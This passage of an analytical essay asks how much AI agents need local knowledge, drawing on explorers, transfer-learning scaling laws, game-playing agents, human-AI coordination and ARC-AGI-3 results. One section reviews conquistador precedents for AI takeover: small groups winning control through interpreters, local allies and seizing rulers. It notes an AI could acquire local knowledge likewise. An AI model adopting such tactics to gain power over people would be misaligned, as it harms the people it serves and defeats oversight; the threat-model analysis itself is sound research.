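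The strongest evidence for Boyd and colleagues' argument comes from local people rather than outsiders. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but couldn't make them. For about forty years they were unable to hunt caribou or catch fish efficiently, and their numbers fell. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. The Polar Inuit hadn't managed to reinvent the tools themselves, even though they had known the country all their lives, knew that such tools existed and badly needed them.

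### Small groups that conquered large societies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three small groups of outsiders that won power over large populations within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

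Cortés depended on interpreters from the start. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spanish castaway, had learned a Mayan language during eight years in Yucatán. Malintzin, an enslaved woman, spoke both Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Through them Cortés learned that many towns resented paying tribute to the Aztecs and that the state of Tlaxcala had been fighting them for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés first and then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but chose to continue the alliance. Smallpox then killed a large part of the Aztec population, including the new emperor. Most of the army that took the capital in 1521 was native.

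Pizarro and Afonso had similar help. Pizarro brought interpreters he had taken as boys on an earlier voyage. He arrived just as a civil war was ending, and peoples the Incas had conquered joined him. Timoja, a local privateer, urged Afonso to attack Goa when its defences were weak.

The newcomers' success in the Americas was partly due to disease. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, so small groups could win without it. But Afonso had warships and reinforcements from home, and he was trying to take ports rather than the large states inland, so his success doesn't show that Cortés could have won without smallpox.

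Technology mattered too, though it's hard to say how much. Before reading further, Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour had helped Cortés most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave this order only a 20% chance of being right.

The local allies also had their own aims. For the Tlaxcalans, the war was a chance to destroy an old enemy with the help of useful foreigners. The best-known accounts come from the Spaniards, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they wrote to justify the conquest. They also hoped for rewards from the king, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their part.

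The conquerors also had experience of conquest. Cortés had spent 15 years in the Caribbean, and the historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that finding interpreters, recruiting allies and seizing the ruler were already routine Spanish methods. The conquerors were therefore partly applying what the Spanish had learned in earlier conquests.

Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. The cases support his view that a group can win control without starting out stronger than everyone else combined, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do so by intelligence alone.

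The outsiders who did well in these stories mostly got local knowledge from local people instead of working it out themselves, and an AI could do the same. Amundsen asked for it, King got it by refusing to leave, and Cortés used both persuasion and force. Burke also used force, but the Yandruwandha could move camp, which people in a city with fields and stores couldn't easily do.

### The expeditions that get left out

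Kokotajlo picked three successes, and it's easy to find similar expeditions that failed. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and again seized local rulers to get food and porters. He died three years later without conquering anything, and about half of his men died too. De Soto failed with the same methods that had worked in Peru, which suggests that Pizarro's success depended a lot on the state of the Inca empire in 1532.

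The lost explorers are also a biased sample, because people write books about expeditions that end in disaster and rarely about travellers who got stuck for a month and coped. Two shipwrecks on the same uninhabited island south of New Zealand in 1864 show how much results can vary even with no local people to ask. Of the 19 men who got ashore from the *Invercauld*, three survived. All five men from the *Grafton* survived for a year and a half. They built a cabin and a forge, and three of them sailed to New Zealand for help in a boat they had strengthened.

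The *Grafton*'s men are the best example here of outsiders working things out for themselves. But they had advantages. The wreck lay close to shore, so they could salvage tools and timber from it. They could also kill sea lions with a club, while seals under the ice at King William Island were much harder to get.

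## How much can a machine learn beforehand, from other data or from simulation?

A machine can learn most of what it needs beforehand if the new setting resembles its training data, or if somebody can state the setting's rules precisely enough to simulate it. It can't learn local facts or conventions beforehand if they don't appear in its data. For example, in a simulated kitchen, some agents that worked very well with copies of themselves kept bumping into people because they expected everyone to walk around the kitchen in the same direction.

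### How far pretraining stretches local data

The *Grafton*'s crew lived partly off what they salvaged from their ship, and a machine can bring much more to a new setting. In transfer learning, developers train a model on one body of data, then use it as the starting point for training on another. The second stage is often fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters using a smaller set of examples from the new setting. A law firm has far too few letters to teach a model English, but it may have enough to teach the firm's style to a model already trained on English.

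Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much the first stage is worth. They trained models of many sizes at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, while others had already trained on English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

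$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from English to Python, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. Then $N^{\beta}$ is about 774 and $D_F^{\alpha}$ about 9.7, so $D_T$ is about 142 million characters. Learning English first was worth 475 times as much Python as the model actually had. With more Python, the formula gives:

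| Local Python (characters) | Python that pretraining was worth | Multiple of local data |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

Each tenfold increase in local data raises the value of pretraining by only about half, so the multiple falls by a factor of 6.6. These figures are rough, and in the paper's own plot of the first case the multiple is about 1,000.

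English helps with Python because programs contain English comments and names. But some of the benefit might have come from stray Python in the English text. To test this, the researchers added a known amount of Python, 0.3% of the total. If stray Python had explained the whole benefit, this would have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from English.

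By the same formula, making a model ten times larger increases what it gets out of pretraining about 2.4 times, roughly the same increase as giving it a hundred times more Python. Size isn't the same as general ability, but larger models are usually more capable, so this is some evidence that a more capable learner needs less local data.

Hernandez and colleagues had guessed that adding other programming languages to the pretraining data would increase the effective data more than tenfold. When those languages made up half the pretraining data, the multiple in the first row of the table rose only from 475 to about 1,800, which is less than fourfold. They concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on other programming languages.

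Pretraining could even do harm when there was plenty of Python to train on. Small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, however much Python they were trained on. The researchers called this "ossification" and compared the models to an athlete who took up a sport late and can't unlearn bad habits.

### What later research changed

Researchers still measure transfer in units of data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the 2021 formula to choose a mixture of training examples. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training methods by how much data a standard method would need to match them.

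The benefit of model size is less clear in some other fields. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, note that earlier comparisons of models for reading heart traces found no consistent gain on new tasks from larger models or more pretraining data. They pretrained more than 120 models and found that the gain depended on the network's design and training method. For example, models that learned from unlabelled recordings gained much more from extra pretraining data than models that learned from experts' diagnoses. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that larger models benefited more. The benefit of size therefore seems to depend on the field and the kind of model, so the constants for Python can't be assumed to hold in a hospital or a factory.

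Ossification also affects language models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that the effect should be worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining. Models with one billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than two trillion tokens, while models with seven billion showed no consistent loss at that point. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied models whose task kept changing abruptly. Its formula implies that a model ten times larger can go through about 6.7 times as many tasks before it starts to lose its ability to adapt, so greater size delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

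A model's initial performance may also be a poor guide to how well it will learn. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameter values small. Some models that performed worse than others after pretraining outperformed them after further training.

It also matters when a model is trained on specialist data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, tested this with small specialist datasets of 300 million tokens. Developers usually save such data for fine-tuning, but the company's models did better when the data was also included repeatedly in pretraining, mixed with ordinary web text. On mathematical proofs, a model with one billion parameters trained this way beat one with three billion that was trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning. The benefit was smallest for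 chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. A firm that buys a finished model can't use this method, because pretraining is already over.

None of this shows whether enough pretraining could make local data unnecessary. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that makes the question easier to state:

$$\text{error} = (G + A\,p^{-a})\,f^{-b} + E$$

Here $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of local data. $E$ is error that no amount of data removes, and the other letters are constants to estimate. As pretraining grows without limit, the term with $A$ disappears, but $G f^{-b}$ remains, and only local data can shrink it. It follows that pretraining can multiply local data by at most

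$$\left(\frac{G + A}{G}\right)^{1/b}$$

For example, if $G$ were a tenth of $G + A$ and $b$ were 0.5, the limit would be 100. Unless $G$ is zero, a model in this position always has something left to learn in the new setting. $G$ should be small where that setting mostly rearranges familiar things, and large where it depends on facts that the pretraining data never contained. *ATLAS* (2025), which measured transfer between every pair of 38 languages, treats both benefit and interference as possible, so prior training may also hinder a learner.

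### A video game without familiar clues

Hernandez and colleagues gave models prior knowledge and measured the gain. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made it harder for people to use their prior knowledge and measured how much worse they played. They built a browser game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink slime. They didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide what things were, without changing the layout, rules or shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

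| What the players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| None of these visual clues | 20 | 40 |

Players of the last version took eleven times as long as players of the first. The two groups were presumably equally intelligent, so most of what looked like quick reasoning in the first group must have come from knowing about keys, doors and spikes. In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Without any of the clues, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise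 the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore leave out the people who struggled most.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to process visually, the researchers gave smaller versions to a program that learned by trial and reward and started with almost no knowledge. Hiding the meanings of objects, or the objects themselves, made no significant difference. The program slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its visual network was designed on the assumption that they would.

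However, the program needed about four million actions to finish a small game that people finished in about 3,000. After the game was redrawn, people needed about 6,500 actions and the program still needed about four million.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward as they did.

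### Experience manufactured from rules

Four million actions would be far too many for a person, but a computer can perform them easily if the environment is itself a program. The machine can then overcome a shortage of experience without reasoning any better.

AlphaZero is the best-known example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go after being given the rules but no human games. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. In training, the program plays both sides. Before each move, it uses the rules to run 800 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. After each game, it adjusts the network to bring its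 estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those produced by the simulations. The improved network makes later simulations more useful.

AlphaZero started by playing random chess moves against itself. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and it later played Stockfish 100 times without losing. Along the way, it also discovered the twelve most popular human openings.

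AlphaZero still relied on experience, not reasoning alone. In nine hours of training, it played 44 million games of chess on thousands of specialised chips. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000, so AlphaZero had the experience of about 200 such lifetimes. It could play so many games because the rules of chess are all a computer needs to simulate one quickly.

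Silver and colleagues used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game had ended and to score it. A simulator has to do all of this correctly, and few places come with rules that accurate. To simulate the breaker panel from earlier, a programmer would have to specify which breaker feeds the kitchen lamp, which is what the newcomer wants to know. Robots can practise in simulated physics, but it only approximates real physics. An agent that builds its own simulator of an unfamiliar game has to discover the rules first.

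An imperfect simulation can greatly reduce how much local experience a model needs, as long as the model can be corrected with local data. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) pretrained models using domain knowledge that was inaccurate to varying degrees. Before fine-tuning, the models pretrained with less accurate knowledge did worse. After fine-tuning on real observations, they all did about equally well, even though there were too few of these observations to train a model from scratch.

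### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is similar to chess in this respect. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the rules of inference are complete and a program can verify every step. An AI system can write a proof, find out at once whether it works and try again, without waiting for a mathematician. The checker can also point to the step that fails, so a wrong attempt is much more informative than a wrong setting on the unworn bicycle lock.

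AI systems made great progress in mathematics in 2026. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

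Unlike AlphaZero, these systems didn't start from scratch, since language models learn a great deal of existing mathematics in pretraining. But the answers to such problems follow from the axioms, so they can be found without gathering information from the outside world. Mathematics is therefore one of the domains that most favour general ability, and results there are a poor guide to how the same systems would do in an unfamiliar office.

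### Strong against one opponent, ordinary among six

Knowing all the rules isn't always enough, even in a board game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to conquer territory on a map of Europe. They secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no one can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

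Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by having it play against itself. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Its average score, corrected for luck, was 78%. It won all 13 games as Austria and most of its games as France, the harder side to play.

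In the full game, seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, and one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA's low score therefore doesn't show that SearchBot was better, since each agent did badly against unfamiliar opponents. The same happened with two DORAs from separate training runs: one scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% against six copies of the first.

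Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later tested DORA in a tournament of 200 games between 62 people and four agents, with one agent and six people in each game. DORA played 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. Its average score of 13% was close to an equal share among seven players. An agent trained with the same method had beaten top players one against one, but in this tournament DORA did no better than an ordinary participant.

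### Why the rules can't supply a convention

Suppose two allies in Diplomacy can attack a neighbour from the north or from the south. One has to move and the other has to support that exact move. The attack works equally well from either direction, but it fails if the allies choose different ones. As with which side of the road to drive on, reasoning can show that the allies need to match but not which option they will choose, because the rules treat north and south alike.

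Self-play picks a convention by accident. Early in training, one option happens to do slightly better, both copies move towards it, and soon neither gains by switching. Another training run may settle on the opposite. Ten independent two-way choices of this kind give 1,024 possible sets of conventions, so an agent would have about one chance in a thousand of landing on the set that the locals use. More self-play makes the agent better at its own set without improving those odds.

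Yet the same ten conventions contain only ten bits of information, so a newcomer could in principle learn them from ten well-chosen observations. Learning conventions often takes little evidence, but it has to be evidence about the people who follow them.

Language is the clearest case. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) point out that agents that developed a way to communicate purely through self-play would almost certainly not invent English, even with infinite computing power. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players give each other hints, agents learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This worked well between the agents, but no human partner would have understood it immediately.

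Some conventions are easier to guess. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. But they already knew New York and roughly how other people there thought, so they were using prior knowledge as well as reasoning.

Two-player competition doesn't have this problem. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, a player who finds that strategy won't lose on average, even to someone with unfamiliar habits.

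*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with two small games how an agent that overestimates an opponent does better than it expected, while one that overestimates a partner can get the worst possible result. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent plans for its partner's best move and expects 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both of them get 1.

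### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this on five kitchen layouts in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out.

Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another learned by playing with a simple model of a human partner. The researchers recorded about 16 games per layout between pairs of people, trained this model on half of the games, and used the other half to build a second simulated human for testing.

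The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and far worse when paired with the simulated human. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better with the simulated human. The pattern was the same but weaker with 60 real people. The agent trained with human data was clearly better in three layouts and about level with the best of the others in the remaining two.

The self-play agents failed because their habits clashed with people's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually stuck to one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot. The person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the top one.

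The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. They noticed an agent's fixed routes and kept out of its way. Because the human partner learned the convention that the agent couldn't, an observer looking only at the team's score might have given the agent some of the credit.

Another possible explanation is that the human model was just more erratic than a trained agent and so prepared its partner for more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since playing with a varied population should have had the same benefit and didn't. But they accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

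### What human data added

In Diplomacy, it wasn't enough to start from human games and then let self-play take over, because the agents drifted away from human habits as training went on. The 2022 team therefore made departures from human play costly throughout. They first trained a model to imitate human players, then had their new agent, Diplodocus, maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

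Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of playing, $u$ is how well it expects to do, and $\tau$ is the imitation of human play. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the measure from the coin example, is how far the agent's choices depart from human ones. If $\lambda$ is very large, the agent imitates people. If it is zero, human play has no effect on the agent's choices, as in DORA. Diplodocus trained with several values of $\lambda$ to represent players who stick to habit more or less closely. In actual games it mostly used a very low value for its own moves, so it chose strong replies while still modeling the other players as human-like.

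In games against a varied set of other programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that had started from human play and then trained freely scored 15%. In the tournament with people, the two versions averaged 27% and 26%, ranking first and third. The margins of error were wide, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA was large. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

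These studies used very different amounts of human data. The kitchen agents improved with about eight recorded games per layout. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an earlier imitation agent on a collection of more than 150,000 human games. Diplomacy has far more situations in which players need to coordinate, and a game record shows only what people did in the situations that came up. The amount of data needed to learn a place's conventions probably depends a lot on how many there are.

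In small environments, an agent can prepare without any human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had an agent generate many different conventions and practise with all of them. When 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only one whose teams scored better than people did with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant. An agent can practise most of the ways two cooks might share a kitchen, but there are too many possible languages for it to prepare for English this way.

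## How well do AI agents learn games whose rules they are not told?

The best AI agents learn small games with hidden rules at least as efficiently as ordinary people do, although in March 2026 they could hardly play such games. In a hidden-rule game, the player has to discover the rules, and often the goal, by playing. Without the rules, an agent can't prepare by simulating the game millions of times, as AlphaZero did with chess.

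### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 without the kind of familiar clues that Dubey and colleagues had hidden from their players. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no numbers, letters, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green meaning "go". The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation tells models that they are playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

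Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require players to combine what they have learned. The designers considered two games too alike if they could find a single program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. The foundation made 135 games and published 25. The private ones are harder and mostly work differently, so studying the public games is of limited help.

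The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean most people can solve them. In the data on the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

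The score measures action efficiency. For each level it is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the median number among people who completed that level on their first attempt. An agent that takes twice as many actions as this baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an agent gets only a little extra credit for beating the baseline.

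The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. An agent that finished every level just before this cut-off would score 4%, so an agent that scores below 1% must have failed most of the levels.

The baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, which makes it harder to match than a typical player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

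### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built. It carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, condenses it.

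ARC Prize announced its latest results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the same figure. The choice of harness still makes a large difference:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

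Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once the model has learned how a game works.

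This is a clear case of general ability reducing the number of local trials a learner needs. But the score doesn't measure computation, and Astra used a lot of it. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the 110 private games. Running Astra on those 55 cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

Astra may also have had practice at similar games. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) suspect in *DiG-bench* that developers now train models in so many artificial environments that many short games resemble ones the models have already seen. If so, some of Astra's efficiency is near transfer from earlier experience. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a generally sceptical commentary, complains that they know little about how the system works.

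Many smaller models still do badly. ARC Prize lists one, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver a few examples from which to infer a rule, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to produce the examples by acting. The gap suggests that deciding what to try is a separate difficulty from inferring the rule, although poor memory over a long game could also explain it.

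A small system built for these games can do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's yearly contest that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best version scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. ARC Prize keeps purpose-built systems like this one separate from its main results.

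### Why the earlier models failed

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored below 0.5%. The models usually noticed what an action did but couldn't work out how it helped. In one game, by its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth, that another key dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to reproduce a target pattern.

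Prior knowledge often misled the models. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Prior knowledge similarly led the human players in Dubey and colleagues' study to go straight to the princess.

Winning a level could also reinforce an agent's false beliefs about the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but Opus kept acting on the same theory on the second level and never recovered.

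These were partly failures of reasoning, but the official harness also made it hard for the models to learn. OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see only about the last 40 frames.

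OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

A list of moves is a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. It may record that pressing a key rotated an object, but not what the player expected to happen or which theory they were testing. Naur's group B had the same difficulty with the compiler's documentation.

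For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning about each move. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses made specifically for the test. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The provider adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were just thinking. The standard harness is still useful for testing whether a model can write notes good enough to work from later.

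### What are the rules worth?

An agent can score low on a hidden-rule game because it failed to find the rules or because it found them and played badly. Battleday and colleagues distinguished between these causes by telling a model the rules.

The DiG-bench test has 70 games made of text, usually a single line of symbols. In one game, the player builds a bridge to cross a barrier. On the third level, the bridge is too short, and the player has to discover that building it while standing on a certain symbol makes it three times as long. In another game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Players have a limited number of steps and lives, but many games include a "creative mode" in which they can experiment without using these up.

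Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When given a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy, Gemini won 69. In the one game it lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two without the description. It also almost stopped using creative mode, since it had little left to find out.

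This is the cleanest measure in this field of how much local knowledge helps, because the same model played the same games with and without being told the rules. Gemini won 51 more games when it was told the rules. Opus 5, a more capable model, won 32 more games than Gemini when neither was told the rules. On this test, then, greater capability made up for about 63% of the wins Gemini missed by not knowing the rules.

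That percentage depends heavily on the choice of games. The researchers designed the games to be just at the limit of what models could do, with finding the rules as the main obstacle. In a game like chess, where the rules are easy to learn but hard to use well, a description of the rules would help much less. Gemini also got complete local knowledge in a few sentences, and Naur's programmers couldn't have given group B anything like that.

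For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, but the participants weren't typical people. The researchers recruited many of them through universities and puzzle-solving communities, and some played a single game for over an hour. On the levels that both people and Gemini completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49, which isn't a significant difference.

Agentic harnesses, which give a model extra tools, didn't help on DiG-bench. On the hardest games, Opus 5 did no better in a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than in DiG-bench's basic harness. One likely reason is that the basic harness already kept each model's reasoning between turns where the developer allowed it.

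Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games in March, completed every level, taking an average of 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. Some of its earlier trouble may therefore have come from the grids or the harness rather than from an inability to discover rules. But five games is a small sample, and the text versions lost some of the spatial logic.

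### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, did find a harness that helped on DiG-bench. Their harness has the model write its theory of the game as a program, and it works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current state of the game and an action and predicts what the player will see next.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the program.
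3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no actions in the real game. The plan might aim to win, or to set up an experiment on something the model doesn't yet understand.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

The model thus builds its own simulator of the game, whereas AlphaZero's developers could supply one. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 of DiG-bench's public games with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. The difference was larger at medium effort, where it won 19 games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 games won and 96 lives lost with the basic harness.

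On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Public games are weaker evidence than private ones, because they are easier and anyone designing a harness can study them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reported an earlier score of 99%, but its scoring was more generous. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran weak games with a stronger model and kept the better score, whereas the 99.2% comes from Fable 5 alone.

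To find out which steps mattered, the team removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

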